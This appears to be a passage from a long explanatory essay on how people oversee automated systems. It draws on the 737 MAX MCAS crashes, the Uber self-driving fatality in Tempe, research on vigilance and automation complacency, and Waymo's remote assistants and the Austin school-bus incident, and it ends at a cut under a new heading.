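Boeing had relied on the turning trim wheel as a clue, but even that was ambiguous because the older Speed Trim System also moves the stabiliser automatically. The Indonesian investigators thought that a crew unaware of MCAS might mistake its movements for those of the older system, although MCAS worked faster. MCAS also moved the stabiliser in bursts and stopped whenever the pilots trimmed, so its movements did not look like the continuous runaway that Boeing expected pilots to recognise.

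After the second MCAS activation, the Lion Air crew extended the flaps for almost two minutes. MCAS did not act with the flaps out, so the activations stopped, but the crew had no way to know they had found a remedy. They then retracted the flaps, and over the next six minutes MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times. They countered each push with the electric trim until the last few, which they countered only partly.

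A different crew had landed the same aircraft safely on its previous flight, with the same fault. After several activations, they noticed that the aircraft was trimming itself nose-down. The captain moved the switches to cut-out, then back to normal, and when the problem returned, to cut-out again. The crew trimmed by hand for the rest of the flight. Afterwards, the captain told an engineer about the airspeed and altitude disagreements and a warning light for the elevator's feel system. These were also symptoms of the faulty sensor, which was still faulty when the next crew took off.

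### Off, and still unable to recover

The Ethiopian crew switched MCAS off, though Boeing's critics and defenders often argue about whether the pilots could have. The Ethiopian Aircraft Accident Investigation Bureau's *Investigation Report on Accident to the B737-MAX8 Reg. ET-AVJ* (2022) records the events to the second. It gives stabiliser positions on a scale where 0 is fully nose-down and the take-off setting was 5.6 units.

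| Time | Event | Stabiliser |
|---|---|---|
| 5:40:00 | MCAS acts for the first time, for 9 seconds | Moves from 4.6 to 2.1 |
| 5:40:14 | The captain trims nose-up for 2 seconds | 2.3 |
| 5:40:22 | MCAS acts again, and after 6 seconds the captain trims against it | Back to 2.3 |
| 5:40:38 | The crew set the cut-out switches | 2.3 |
| 5:40:43 | MCAS commands a third movement | Does not move |
| 5:41:56 | The first officer reports that manual trim is not working | Still far nose-down |
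| 5:43:11 | The crew have restored electric trim and use it briefly, twice | 2.3 |
| 5:43:21 | MCAS acts for the last time, for 5 seconds | Moves from 2.3 to 1.0 |
| 5:43:44 | The recordings end | |

The cut-out switches worked as designed. They disconnected the stabiliser's motor from every electrical command, including those from MCAS and the pilots' own trim switches. The stabiliser stayed where it was, less than half-way back to the take-off setting, because the captain had cancelled the second MCAS activation but little of the first. From then on, staying level took an average pull of 94 pounds (about 43 kilograms) on the column. The nose rose when both pilots pulled and dropped when only one did.

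The pilots could now move the stabiliser only by turning a wheel by hand. Air pressing on the tail resists the wheel, more so at high speed and when the pilots are pulling hard on the column. By then the aircraft had passed its limit of 340 knots. The first officer proposed trying the wheel and reported within nine seconds that it was not working. Each control might have been adequate alone, but pulling on the column made the wheel harder to turn, and letting go of the column would have let the nose drop.

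MCAS had been off for two and a half minutes when the captain said "Put them up", and a click followed. The crew had apparently restored the power to get their electric trim back. They pressed the trim switches twice, briefly, which allowed MCAS to activate again five seconds later. Within 3.5 seconds the nose went from slightly above the horizon to 7.8 degrees below it. The recordings stopped 23 seconds after this activation began, with the aircraft diving at more than 40 degrees.

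The Ethiopian crew could switch MCAS off, as the earlier Lion Air crew had done, but the same switches also cut the electric trim, so the pilots had to correct any remaining nose-down trim by hand. The Lion Air crew had countered the nose-down movements before cutting the power, so they probably had less to correct. The Ethiopian crew needed to trim first and switch off second. In 38 seconds, they had correctly identified the stabiliser as the problem and chosen the prescribed switches. They could safely do without MCAS, but they still needed the trim motor. A switch that disconnected only the automatic commands would have stopped MCAS and left the pilots their electric trim.

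### What the crews contributed

Koenig and Krisher, in *Safety board*, reported for the Associated Press that Boeing maintained the pilots should have been able to diagnose the problem quickly and follow a long-standing procedure. Some evidence supports a weaker version of this view. The Ethiopian pilots remarked on their speed several times, but the engines stayed near take-off power for most of the flight, and the speed made the manual wheel harder to turn. Restoring the trim power also went against instructions. In November 2018, after the first crash, the FAA had ordered an addition to the flight manual describing repeated nose-down trim from a faulty sensor. The addition emphasised that the cut-out switches should stay off for the rest of the flight, and Ethiopian Airlines had recorded the revision.

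Experience may also have mattered. The captain had 8,122 flying hours, 103 of them on the MAX, but the first officer had only 361 hours in total. The Ethiopian Aircraft Accident Investigation Bureau nevertheless named only MCAS and the sensor data that triggered it as the probable cause. The NTSB objected that the investigation had paid too little attention to human performance, and took the unusual step of publishing its comments separately. According to Flightradar24, the French investigators did the same. The Indonesian report on Lion Air was broader. *Lion Air Flight 610* (Molloy, 2019) counts nine contributing factors in it and describes Boeing as the catalyst but not the sole cause. Euronews (2019) lists inadequate training and poor maintenance alongside the aircraft's design.

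Better training or a lower power setting might well have saved one of the flights. But the certification relied on an assumption about pilots in general, and saving one flight would not have justified it.

| Who faced the fault | What they did | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Pilots as Boeing assumed | Counter it within about 4 seconds | No loss of control |
| First test pilot, 2012 | Reacted in about 4 seconds | Stopped the runaway |
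| Second test pilot, 2012 | Took more than 10 seconds | "Catastrophic" |
| Lion Air, previous flight | Used the cut-out switches after several activations | Landed |
| Lion Air 610 | Countered more than 20 activations with electric trim | Crashed |
| Ethiopian 302 | Used the cut-out switches after 38 seconds | Crashed |

The times are not strictly comparable, because the test pilots expected to be tested and had no false alarms to deal with. These easier conditions make the comparison worse for Boeing's assumption. The NTSB noted that all three airline crews responded differently and none as Boeing had assumed. It also cited the principle, generally accepted by experts, that a system should limit the consequences of human error. The NTSB did not analyse the pilots' actions in its recommendations, so it could criticise Boeing's assumptions in 2019 and, in 2022, the neglect of crew performance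 without contradicting itself.

Some of what looks like poor airmanship also stemmed from the faulty sensor. Its false reading made the captain's airspeed display too low and left the autothrottle without valid commands, with no explicit alert. The crew had to notice this, reduce power by hand and hold the nose up at the same time, while the control column shook to warn them of a stall. According to CBS News, Boeing later acknowledged that its assumptions about response times had been wrong.

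### Limiting what the system can do

Aviation authorities grounded the 737 MAX worldwide for 20 months. In its 2019 statement on the Lion Air report, Boeing described three changes to MCAS. The system would act only if both sensors agreed, it would respond only once to a false reading, and pilots would always be able to overpower it with the column. Boeing also said it was updating manuals and training.

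| Original MCAS | Redesigned MCAS | Effect on the pilots' task |
|---|---|---|
| One sensor could trigger it | Both sensors must agree | A single broken sensor no longer creates the emergency |
| Could act again after every correction | Acts once | Nose-down movements no longer add up |
| Could move the stabiliser beyond what the column could counter | The column can always override it | The crew can hold the nose up before they understand the fault |

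The last two changes limit the system's authority, meaning how much it can do before anyone steps in. Like the cap that ESMA wants on the running total of an algorithm's orders, they prevent a series of permitted steps from adding up to a disaster. A crew who take 38 seconds, or who never work out what is wrong, can still fly the aircraft. Training, by contrast, helps only if the pilots recall the right procedure while the alarms are sounding. The drawback is that MCAS is unavailable when the sensors disagree, which is acceptable for a function that matters only in unusual conditions. Two sensors could also fail in the same way, but this is less likely than one failing, and the limit on authority would still apply.

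The redesign corrected one system, but Boeing told the NTSB that it used the same assumptions about pilots for flight controls on all its models. The NTSB therefore asked the FAA to require manufacturers to consider every alert that might accompany a failure. It also asked the FAA to develop tested methods for checking how pilots respond, and wanted cockpit systems that show a crew which action to take first when several alerts occur together.

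In December 2020, Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, which requires manufacturers to disclose safety-critical systems to the FAA, including those that move the flight controls without a pilot's command. When manufacturers significantly change an existing design, they must also assess how the change affects the whole aircraft, using realistic pilot response times.

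## The Tempe crash, 2018: a driver employed to watch

The 737 MAX pilots were flying by hand when MCAS activated, so their attention was on the aircraft. Uber's test drivers in Arizona had little to do except watch their self-driving cars in case they made a mistake. On the evening of 18 March 2018, in the Phoenix suburb of Tempe, one of these cars struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a wide road. The driver, Rafaela Vasquez, had looked down about six seconds before the impact and looked up again about one second before it.

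The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs the crash from the car's data and camera footage. Uber's Advanced Technologies Group had installed an experimental driving system in the car, a Volvo XC90. On routes Uber had mapped, the system steered, braked, changed lanes and stopped at traffic lights by itself.

Vasquez was on the loop. Uber told its drivers to watch the road and the system, keep their hands just above the wheel and a foot above the brake, and take over in an emergency. Steering, braking or accelerating disengaged the system at once. Drivers also had to record unusual events on a tablet.

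### The last six seconds

| Seconds before impact | Driving system | Vasquez |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | | Looks down |
| 5.6 | Radar detects Herzberg, 107 metres ahead, and the software classifies her as a vehicle | Looking down |
| 5.2 | Lidar, which measures distance with laser light, detects an unknown object, assumed to be stationary | Looking down |
| 4.2 | Vehicle, assumed to be stationary | Looking down |
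| 3.9 | Vehicle, expected to continue along the next lane | Looking down |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches several times between vehicle and unknown object | Looking down |
| 2.6 | Bicycle, assumed to be stationary | Looking down |
| 2.5 | Bicycle, expected to continue along the next lane | Looking down |
| 1.5 | Unknown object, partly in the car's lane; the software plans to steer around it | Looking down |
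| 1.2 | Bicycle in the car's path; the software recognises an emergency and holds back braking for one second | Looks up about 0.2 seconds later |
| 0.2 | Sounds an alert and plans to slow down gradually | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 | Disengages | Turns the wheel |
| 0 | The car hits Herzberg at 39 mph | Brakes 0.7 seconds later |

The sensors detected Herzberg early, but the software could not predict her path correctly. It based its predictions on an object's type and previous positions, and it discarded those positions whenever it changed the classification. It therefore repeatedly treated Herzberg, who was walking steadily across the road, as a new object with no known movement. The software never classified her as a pedestrian, and Uber had not designed it to account for pedestrians away from a crossing. Yet Uber trained its drivers for this hazard, using motorised dummies on a closed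 course, and drivers told the NTSB that they routinely met such pedestrians.

By the time the software recognised the emergency, avoiding a collision required stronger braking than Uber allowed it to use. Uber limited deceleration to 7 metres per second squared, about 0.7 g, and the rate at which deceleration could increase to 5 metres per second cubed. It had also added a one-second delay before emergency braking, because false alarms could make the car brake violently for no reason. During the delay, the software checked the hazard and looked for another path. The driver could also take over, but the car gave no signal that the delay had begun. After the delay, the car braked if it could still prevent a crash within the limits. Otherwise, it sounded an alert and slowed gently, because Uber had not designed it to brake hard merely to make an impact less severe.

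An attentive driver would have had little time to brake. The car was coming out of a bend when the radar detected Herzberg, and drivers in a bend don't usually look beyond their own lane. The NTSB therefore also measured the available time from the end of the bend, when the car was 3.9 seconds and 74 metres from the point of impact. It estimated that a driver could have stopped in time by braking fully within 1.9 seconds of leaving the bend, or within 3.5 seconds of the radar's first detection.

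This estimate is cautious, because it subtracts the 2.1 seconds the car needs to stop from the time to impact, although a braking car covers less ground in 2.1 seconds than one at full speed. Police found that the car could decelerate at 0.92 g, or about 9 metres per second squared. At 44 mph, which is 19.7 metres per second, the stopping distance is

19.7² / (2 × 9) ≈ 21 metres

and the car covered its last 21 metres in a little over a second. On this calculation, full braking might just have stopped it at the moment when the software began its delay. Either way, the time budget had run out before the alert sounded, with the car less than four metres from Herzberg.

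Uber had also disabled Volvo's collision warning and automatic emergency braking whenever its own system was driving. It did so because the two companies' radars used the same frequencies and the brake unit could not prioritize commands from two systems. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's walk across the road, assuming that its sensors worked perfectly. Its standard system warned the driver 2.5 seconds before impact and started braking 1.4 seconds before. In 17 variations the car slowed enough for her to get past, and in the other three it hit her at less than 10 mph. Volvo was testing its own product, but Thatcham Research in the United Kingdom repeated the situation on a closed course with a dummy, and a standard XC90 either avoided the dummy or slowed significantly. After the crash, Uber changed the frequency of its radars and agreed with Volvo on which braking commands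 would take priority. By December 2018, the two systems could run together.

### What the driver could see

Four days after the crash, a police officer drove the same car slowly along the road at night and could see a colleague with a bicycle from 194 metres away. The officer knew where to look, but NTSB investigators also judged the street lighting sufficient. The car's video makes the road look darker than it was. The investigators concluded that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and start to respond, and would probably have avoided the crash or made it less severe.

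Even a driver who saw Herzberg would have had to work out whether the car was going to brake. The tablet showed the route and the car's movement, so drivers had to infer from the car's behaviour whether it had recognised a hazard. Uber expected them to intervene only if a collision was imminent, not just because the software had misclassified something. About 1.5 seconds before impact, the car began to slow for a right turn, which a driver could have mistaken for a response to Herzberg. Waiting to see what the car would do would have used up part of the same two to four seconds.

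Vasquez was not watching the road closely enough to face this decision. While the car was moving on public roads that evening, she spent 34 per cent of the time looking down towards the bottom of the centre console. In the last three minutes she looked down 23 times. Her longest look, on the same stretch of road during the previous lap, lasted 26.5 seconds, long enough for a car at the speed limit to travel more than 500 metres.

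Her phone was streaming a television programme throughout the trip, and the NTSB concluded that she was looking at it. According to NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* (2023), her lawyers later said that she was instead reading a work messaging app on a company phone on her knee, while the programme played on her own phone on the passenger seat.

### One driver instead of two

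Until the autumn of 2017, Uber put two people in each test car, one behind the wheel and one recording events on a laptop. In September and October, Uber replaced the laptop with the tablet and gave both jobs to the driver, which allowed it to run more cars. Fortune (2019) reported that other companies, such as General Motors' affiliate Cruise, used two people. Vasquez had started her training in the second seat and switched to working alone on 25 October.

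The tablet made recording easier, but the driver now had to look away from the road to use it. A second person could also have spotted Herzberg, and the NTSB thought that a colleague's presence reminded drivers of their responsibilities. Two people can miss the same thing, so a colleague might not have prevented Herzberg's death, but it is hard to imagine Vasquez watching television for 39 minutes with someone in the next seat.

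Uber could also have checked on its drivers using the camera pointed at them in each car. Managers rarely watched the recordings, and usually only after someone had reported a possible violation. Even so, between April 2017 and February 2018 they caught 18 drivers breaking the ban on phones, of whom they retrained nine and dismissed nine. Uber kept no record of checks that found nothing, so the rate of phone use can't be calculated, but 18 cases from so few checks should have led to regular checks. Vasquez had received an award for her performance in the last quarter of 2017, and investigators found no evidence that anyone had watched her recordings before the crash.

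The division had no safety department and no manager working solely on the risks of testing. Uber treated the driver as its main protection in an emergency, but it had removed the second person from the car, disabled Volvo's automatic braking and suppressed its own system's braking for one critical second.

### Why people stop watching

In 1943, the psychologist Norman Mackworth was commissioned to find out why British airborne radar operators were missing German submarines. *Understanding vigilance and its decrement* (Hemmerich, Luna and colleagues, 2025) describes the test he devised. Volunteers watched a hand move around a plain white background in regular steps and reported the occasional double step. Over two hours, their detection rate dropped steeply in the first 30 minutes and then declined more slowly. Psychologists call this decline the vigilance decrement, which is the source of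 the half-hour limit in Bainbridge's article.

*The vigilance decrement* (Klein and Feltmate, 2025) reviews the research since then. Mackworth himself found that a telephone call, a half-hour break or feedback on performance could reduce or remove the decline. Urging people to be especially attentive had no effect, which suggests that an instruction to pay attention is a weak main safeguard for a company to rely on.

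Researchers still disagree about what declines. Observers may get worse at telling signals from non-signals, or they may become more reluctant to report a signal when they are unsure. Signal detection theory separates the two by comparing hits, the share of signals that people report, with false alarms, the share of non-signals that they report by mistake. Sensitivity is

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

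where z converts each rate into standard deviations on a normal curve. In the hypothetical figures below, the hit rate falls for three different reasons.

| Observer | Hits | False alarms | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start of the watch | 84% | 2.3% | 3.0 |
| More reluctant to report | 50% | 0.13% | 3.0 |
| Worse at telling signals apart | 50% | 2.3% | 2.0 |
| Unchanged, but looks away half the time | 42% | 1.15% | 2.1 |

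In 1963, Broadbent and Gregory found that people became more reluctant to report signals but no less sensitive to them, while Jane Mackworth and Taylor found that sensitivity fell. Some researchers then proposed that reluctance explains most missed signals when events come slowly, and that loss of sensitivity matters more as they come faster. Klein and Feltmate point to a third explanation, that people stop attending to the display. As the last row shows, looking away lowers hits and false alarms together, so it is easy to mistake for a loss of sensitivity. According to Hemmerich and colleagues, some recent studies support reluctance and lapses of attention more consistently than a loss of sensitivity. Lupiáñez, Luna and Smilek (2026), in *Advances in vigilance research*, call the decline one of the most robust findings in cognitive psychology but consider its cause unsettled.

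The vigilance decrement doesn't fully explain what happened in Tempe. According to *Underload on the Road* (2021), performance falls mainly in the first 15 minutes and then levels off. Vasquez's phone began streaming at 9:16 p.m., about three minutes before the car reached a public road, so her attention had not had time to fade on that trip.

Automation complacency fits better. It means inadequate monitoring of an automated system, typically one that seldom fails. Vasquez had completed the route 73 times with the system driving. On the previous lap she looked down for 26.5 seconds and nothing happened, and a driver who repeatedly looks away without consequence has little reason to stop. The NTSB regarded her distraction as both deliberate and a typical effect of complacency. It can be both, since people can choose to look away because past experience makes it seem safe.

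The NTSB cites evidence of complacency from simulated industrial monitoring, air traffic control, aviation crashes and the grounding of a passenger ship. People are worse at detecting failures when failures are rare, which can cancel out the benefit of better automation. Suppose a system fails ten times in 1,000 hours and the driver catches nine of the failures. Engineers then improve it so that it fails only twice in 1,000 hours, but the driver now catches only one. The driver still misses one failure every 1,000 hours, even though the system is five times as reliable. A large enough improvement would reduce the number of missed failures, but a company can't assume that its drivers will stay equally alert as the system gets better.

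### Taking back control

Under the levels of driving automation defined by SAE International, an engineering standards body, the driver of a Level 2 car must watch the road throughout while the car steers and controls its speed. At Level 3, the driver may stop watching but must take over when the car asks. Many take-over experiments begin with such a request. Vasquez had to notice the problem herself, as a Level 2 driver does, and times measured from a request leave out the time it takes to notice a problem.

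Eriksson and Stanton asked drivers in a simulator to resume control when nothing was urgent (*Take-over time in highly automated vehicles*, 2017). According to Eureka Magazine, the 26 participants, aged 20 to 52, travelled at a simulated 70 mph, with and without a distracting task. They took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds to resume control, and the distracting task made their responses slower and more variable. The researchers urged designers to consider this whole range and not just the average (University of Southampton, *‘Takeover time’ in driverless cars crucial to safety*, 2017). Earlier experiments with urgent requests had found a median of 2.5 seconds, though some drivers took up to 15.

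At 70 mph a car travels 31.3 metres every second. If it then brakes at 7 metres per second squared, it needs another 70 metres to stop.

| Take-over time | Distance before the driver has control | Distance including the stop |
|---|---|---|
| 1.9 seconds | 59 metres | 129 metres |
| 2.5 seconds | 78 metres | 148 metres |
| 15 seconds | 469 metres | 539 metres |
| 25.7 seconds | 804 metres | 874 metres |

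The slowest time probably overstates what a driver needs in an emergency, because nobody in that experiment had a reason to hurry. But all these times can also understate the problem, because researchers usually stop timing when the driver has switched off the automation, which may take only a touch on the wheel. The driver may still not know what is in the next lane or why they had to take over.

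For example, a driver might grip the wheel after two seconds but need another six to check the mirrors and understand the traffic. At 70 mph, the car has travelled 63 metres by the time the driver takes control and 250 metres by the time the driver knows where it is safe to steer. Some researchers therefore also measure how well people drive after taking over, but they have lacked standard measures.

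Vasquez took control 0.18 seconds after the alert. That is too fast to be a response to the sound, so she was probably already reacting to what she saw when she looked up. She didn't brake until after the impact.

### What helps drivers pay attention

Warnings can work if they come early enough. About 19 minutes before the crash, Vasquez's car alerted her that its system was disengaging, and she took control three seconds later. If she had responded as quickly to a warning 4.5 seconds before the impact, she would have had just enough distance to stop. In a simulation Uber ran later, its improved software recognised Herzberg at that point. But an unexpected pedestrian is harder to respond to than a routine request to take the wheel, and the software can only warn of a hazard it has recognised. Software that recognises a hazard 4.5 seconds ahead can also brake by itself, as Uber's did in the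 simulation.

In an early experiment that Klein and Feltmate describe, 30-second interruptions every five minutes markedly reduced the decline in attention. *Audiovisual messages may improve the processing of traffic information and driver attention* (2024) presents evidence from recordings of brain activity during partially automated driving. Better attention in such recordings is encouraging, but it doesn't show that the messages prevent crashes.

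After the crash, Uber installed cameras that sound a chime when the driver looks away for several seconds and send a report to a supervisor. This gives drivers an interruption and feedback, which helped Mackworth's volunteers, and it would have caught Vasquez within minutes. But the cameras detect only where people look, and a driver can face the road while thinking about something else. The NTSB thought the change began to address the problem but had no figures on its effect. After a fatal Tesla crash in Florida in 2016, the NTSB had also asked six manufacturers of Level 2 cars to improve how they detect and warn inattentive drivers, and most responded with plans.

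Practice can improve detection too. One researcher reported at a 1961 symposium that people detected more signals and raised fewer false alarms from one day to the next. But knowing what to look for does little to help a driver who isn't watching the road. Vasquez had completed three weeks of training, and the NTSB ruled out lack of knowledge as a cause of the crash.

Uber also brought back the second person, limited drivers to four hours behind the wheel per shift and required a break after two hours. The break comes late if attention falls mainly in the first half hour. Limiting test speeds to 25 mph was a more dependable change, because it gives drivers more time however attentive they are. At the deceleration the police measured, a car stops in about 7 metres from 25 mph, compared with 21 metres from 44 mph.

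When Herzberg died, Arizona required none of these measures, only that someone, inside the car or elsewhere, could direct its movement if necessary. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which sets US vehicle safety standards, had no standard for automated driving systems and only invited companies to submit their own safety assessments. In November 2019, the NTSB recommended that NHTSA make these assessments mandatory and check that they included adequate monitoring of drivers' attention. It also asked Arizona to allow testing only after approving a company's plan for dealing with inattentive drivers.

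### Who took the blame

The NTSB named Vasquez's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause. It said Uber's poor risk assessment, weak oversight of drivers and lack of measures against complacency contributed, as did Herzberg's decision to cross where she did and Arizona's insufficient oversight. The NTSB doesn't assign legal liability, so it left that to prosecutors.

In a March 2019 letter, the Yavapai County Attorney found "no basis for criminal liability" for Uber and gave no reasons, according to the law firm Jones Day (2019). The letter also referred Vasquez to the Tempe police for further investigation (Shepardson and Somerville, 2019). Uber had settled with Herzberg's family soon after the crash, according to Meyer (2019). Prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment, and a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised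 probation.

The driver was in what Elish (2019) calls a moral crumple zone. A person in this position has limited control over an automated system but takes the blame when it fails, which protects the system and the company behind it. The term comes from the crumple zone of a car, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside.

The description only partly fits Tempe. Vasquez had a working brake pedal and probably enough time to use it, so it was reasonable to hold her partly responsible. But she had no control over the software's one-second delay, the disabled Volvo brakes or the decision to have her work alone, and she was the only one to face criminal charges. At her sentencing, the prosecutor told the judge that she "had one job and one job only", to keep her eyes on the road. But five months before the crash, Uber had also given her work that required her to look at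 a tablet.

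## Waymo's remote assistants: answering the car's questions

Vasquez sat behind a steering wheel and had to notice for herself when her car needed help. Waymo, the self-driving unit of Google's parent company Alphabet, runs driverless taxis that carry nobody who can take over. The software does all the driving, but when it can't interpret a situation, the car may slow down or stop and send a question to a person at a screen, perhaps in another country. The industry calls this remote assistance.

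*Aurora Responses to Request for Information* (Interiano, 2026), a reply to a US senator, compares the job at Aurora, which runs driverless trucks, to that of a dispatcher who advises human drivers. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) rejects a comparison with aircraft dispatchers, who follow a flight from start to finish. Waymo's agents answer individual requests and don't follow any car. Each agent usually deals with a request within seconds, then returns to a pool to wait for the next one, which may come from any vehicle in the fleet.

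Sometimes the agent only has to say whether a car is clean or empty, and sometimes the agent has to suggest a path around an obstacle. The agent can't steer, brake or accelerate. According to Waymo's letter to the senator, the software keeps driving while it waits for advice and can reject that advice. In a video Waymo published, an agent suggests a path and the car waits until a cyclist has passed.

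In February 2026, Waymo had about 70 agents on duty at any time for about 3,000 vehicles, or roughly 43 vehicles each. Half of the agents worked in the United States and half in the Philippines. The fleet drove more than 4 million miles a week, or about 340 miles per agent per hour. Nobody could watch that much driving, so the arrangement works only if the cars seldom need an answer. Waymo says that the software resolves the "vast majority" of its requests before an agent replies, so those requests don't count as human checks.

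An agent with a question to answer has a reason to look at the screen, and so is less prone to the inattention that affected Vasquez. But if the software makes an error without registering uncertainty, it may never send the agent a question. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which Waymo submitted to NHTSA, describes such a fault. After a software release in August 2025, some cars that had stopped or were stopping for a school bus wrongly calculated that they were in its way, and drove on while the bus's lights were still flashing. Waymo linked 12 traffic citations to the fault, and its explanation does not involve a remote agent.

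### The school bus in Austin

Waymo finished installing a correction in all 3,067 affected vehicles on 17 November 2025. Eight weeks later, one of its cars correctly stopped for a school bus in Austin, Texas, then drove past it after a remote assistant gave the car a wrong answer. The NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes the sequence of events.

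At about 7:55 a.m. on 12 January 2026, the bus was picking up children on East Oltorf Street, an undivided road with two lanes in each direction and a speed limit of 35 mph. The bus's red lights were flashing and both stop arms were out. The empty Waymo car came from the opposite direction and was the first vehicle to stop. Three other vehicles then passed the bus in the lane beside it.

The car sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" While it waited, a fourth vehicle passed the bus. An agent in Novi, Michigan, answered "No", and the car drove past the bus while its stop arms were still out. The vehicle behind the car did the same, and there was no crash.

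The NTSB published this account as preliminary in March 2026 and still labelled it preliminary in September. It has not determined a probable cause, and the account leaves out what the agent could see, how long they looked and why they answered "No". The agent may have misread the picture, or taken the passing traffic as a sign that the bus wasn't loading. The office of Senator Edward Markey, who was investigating remote assistance at the time, asked whether the agent had a US driving licence and whether a slow connection had delivered an outdated picture. Neither is a likely explanation. Waymo exempts only its agents in the Philippines from holding a US licence. The median delay to its US centres is 150 milliseconds, and the stop arms were out the whole time the car was waiting.

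CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses* reported that the inquiry could last 12 to 14 months. In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, expected it to take 12 to 24 months. The NTSB has since added an incident from 25 March 2026 to the investigation, according to Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle*.

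On 9 November 2026, NHTSA began examining whether the 2025 correction had worked, because most of the known violations happened after Waymo had installed it. The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* also quotes Waymo's reply that it had received no citations since March. NHTSA has not yet established the causes, so it is unclear how many of the later violations followed a wrong answer from an agent and how many came from the software alone.

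Waymo's chief safety officer told CBS News that its cars behave better around school buses than human drivers, who had committed more than 10,000 violations a year in Austin before the school district reportedly reduced the number. That may be true, and five other vehicles passed the same bus that morning. But Austin has far more human drivers than Waymo cars, so a fair comparison would have to account for how often each group met a stopped bus.

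### How an answer can remove the car's caution

The agent in Novi supplied one fact, in answer to a question that did not mention driving past the bus. The software then determined what the car did with that fact. Someone who believes they are labelling a picture may look less carefully than someone who knows they are about to send a car past a group of children.

The answer "no" was also ambiguous. It could mean that the vehicle wasn't a school bus, that its signals were off, or that the agent couldn't see any signals. In the last case the car should have stayed where it was. A wrong "no" is also much worse than a wrong "yes", because it puts children at risk, while a wrong "yes" only delays an empty car until the bus leaves.

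Before the answer arrived, the car's uncertainty was keeping the children safe, because the car stood still. How far an answer should reduce that caution depends on how sure the software already was. Suppose it puts the probability that the signals are active at p, and agents give the wrong answer with probability e. After a "No", the probability that the signals are active is

p × e / (p × e + (1 − p) × (1 − e))

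The table applies this to hypothetical agents who are wrong 2 per cent of the time.

| Probability of active signals before the answer | After the agent answers "No" |
|---|---|
| 50% | 2% |
| 90% | 16% |
| 99% | 67% |

If the software was 99 per cent sure that the signals were active, it should still treat them as active, and the car should stay put. Even if it was only 90 per cent sure, a one-in-six chance of illegally passing a loading school bus is far too high. The formula also assumes that the agent and the software err independently. If the same poor image misleads both, the agent's answer is less informative than the figures in the table imply.

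Waymo hasn't published how its software weighs a remote assistant's answer against the car's sensor data. In Austin, the software may have had very low confidence in its own assessment, or it may have treated "No" as final. The car may also have been about to move anyway, though the order of events makes this less likely.

All seven companies that Senator Edward J. Markey questioned gave assurances that their vehicles would not act on dangerous advice. His office's *Remote Back Seat Operators* argues that the Austin incident casts doubt on those assurances. It does, but mainly for answers to questions that the car sent because it could not settle the matter itself. A car can reject a path that leads into a cyclist because its sensors detect the cyclist, but it has much weaker grounds for rejecting one of these answers. The car in Austin might still have braked for a child in the road, but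 the law requires drivers to stop because a child can appear too late for braking to help.

A safer design could keep the car in place until its cameras detect that the stop arms have folded in, or require a second agent to confirm a "No". Waymo could also show the agent what the car will do next, so that an agent who sees a planned path leading past a school bus has a second chance to notice the mistake. At Motional, the car sends its proposed plan and a description of the situation, and the agent approves the plan or suggests another. Zoox's staff can see the software's planned actions.

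### What the companies disclosed to Markey

Markey, a Democrat from Massachusetts, wrote to the seven companies on 3 February 2026, and his office published its findings at the end of March. The table combines the companies' letters with figures they later gave his staff. The delays are one-way and not strictly comparable, since some are averages and others are worst cases.

| Company | What a remote person can do | Network delay |
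|---|---|---|
| Aurora | Advise the truck | Not given |
| May Mobility | Suggest or approve driving choices | 100 to 140 milliseconds, 500 at worst |
| Motional | Approve the car's plan or suggest another path | 300 milliseconds to the agent, 80 back |
| Nuro | Give limited, structured input | 200 milliseconds |
| Tesla | Advise, change the path, nudge the car forwards or backwards, and drive it slowly as a last resort | Not given |
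| Waymo | Answer questions and suggest paths | 150 milliseconds in the US, 250 from abroad |
| Zoox | Assess the scene or suggest a path | 333 milliseconds at worst |

Only Tesla said its staff may drive a car remotely. They can take control when the car is moving at 2 mph or less, if the software grants access, and can then drive it at up to 10 mph. Tesla describes this as a way to move a car out of a bad position without waiting for someone to reach it. Waymo has a more limited tool for a car that has stopped in a lane of a fast road. A specially trained agent can prompt the car to creep onto the shoulder at 2 mph, with the steering at fixed angles. Waymo said nobody had used the tool outside training.

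None of the companies would disclose how often their vehicles need help. Waymo also treated its ratio of agents to vehicles as a trade secret, although its published numbers are enough to work out the average. The average gives little indication of how many cars request help at once or how long the slowest answer takes. Markey had also asked about crashes and near misses that remote assistance contributed to. Motional said it had had none, while Waymo and May Mobility considered the information confidential.

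May Mobility argued that assistance rates are not comparable between companies and could mislead. A falling rate can indeed mislead, because it can mean that the software has improved or only that it has become more confident. Error rates would be more informative, especially if companies reported separately how often an agent wrongly told a car that it was safe to go. Waymo audits its agents' answers and decertifies agents who make mistakes, so it probably has some of these figures. The certification company TÜV SÜD also audited Waymo's programme in 2025 and confirmed that it followed the industry's guidance, but an audit of training and procedures doesn't show how often the answers are right.

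Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026) reported that Markey urged federal safety officials to investigate. He also planned a bill setting reporting requirements and standards for agents' locations, qualifications and network delay (Office of Senator Edward J. Markey). The agent in the Austin case worked in Michigan, probably over a fast connection, so limits on location and delay would probably not have prevented the error. Reporting requirements might at least reveal how common such errors are.

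### Why advice tolerates delay

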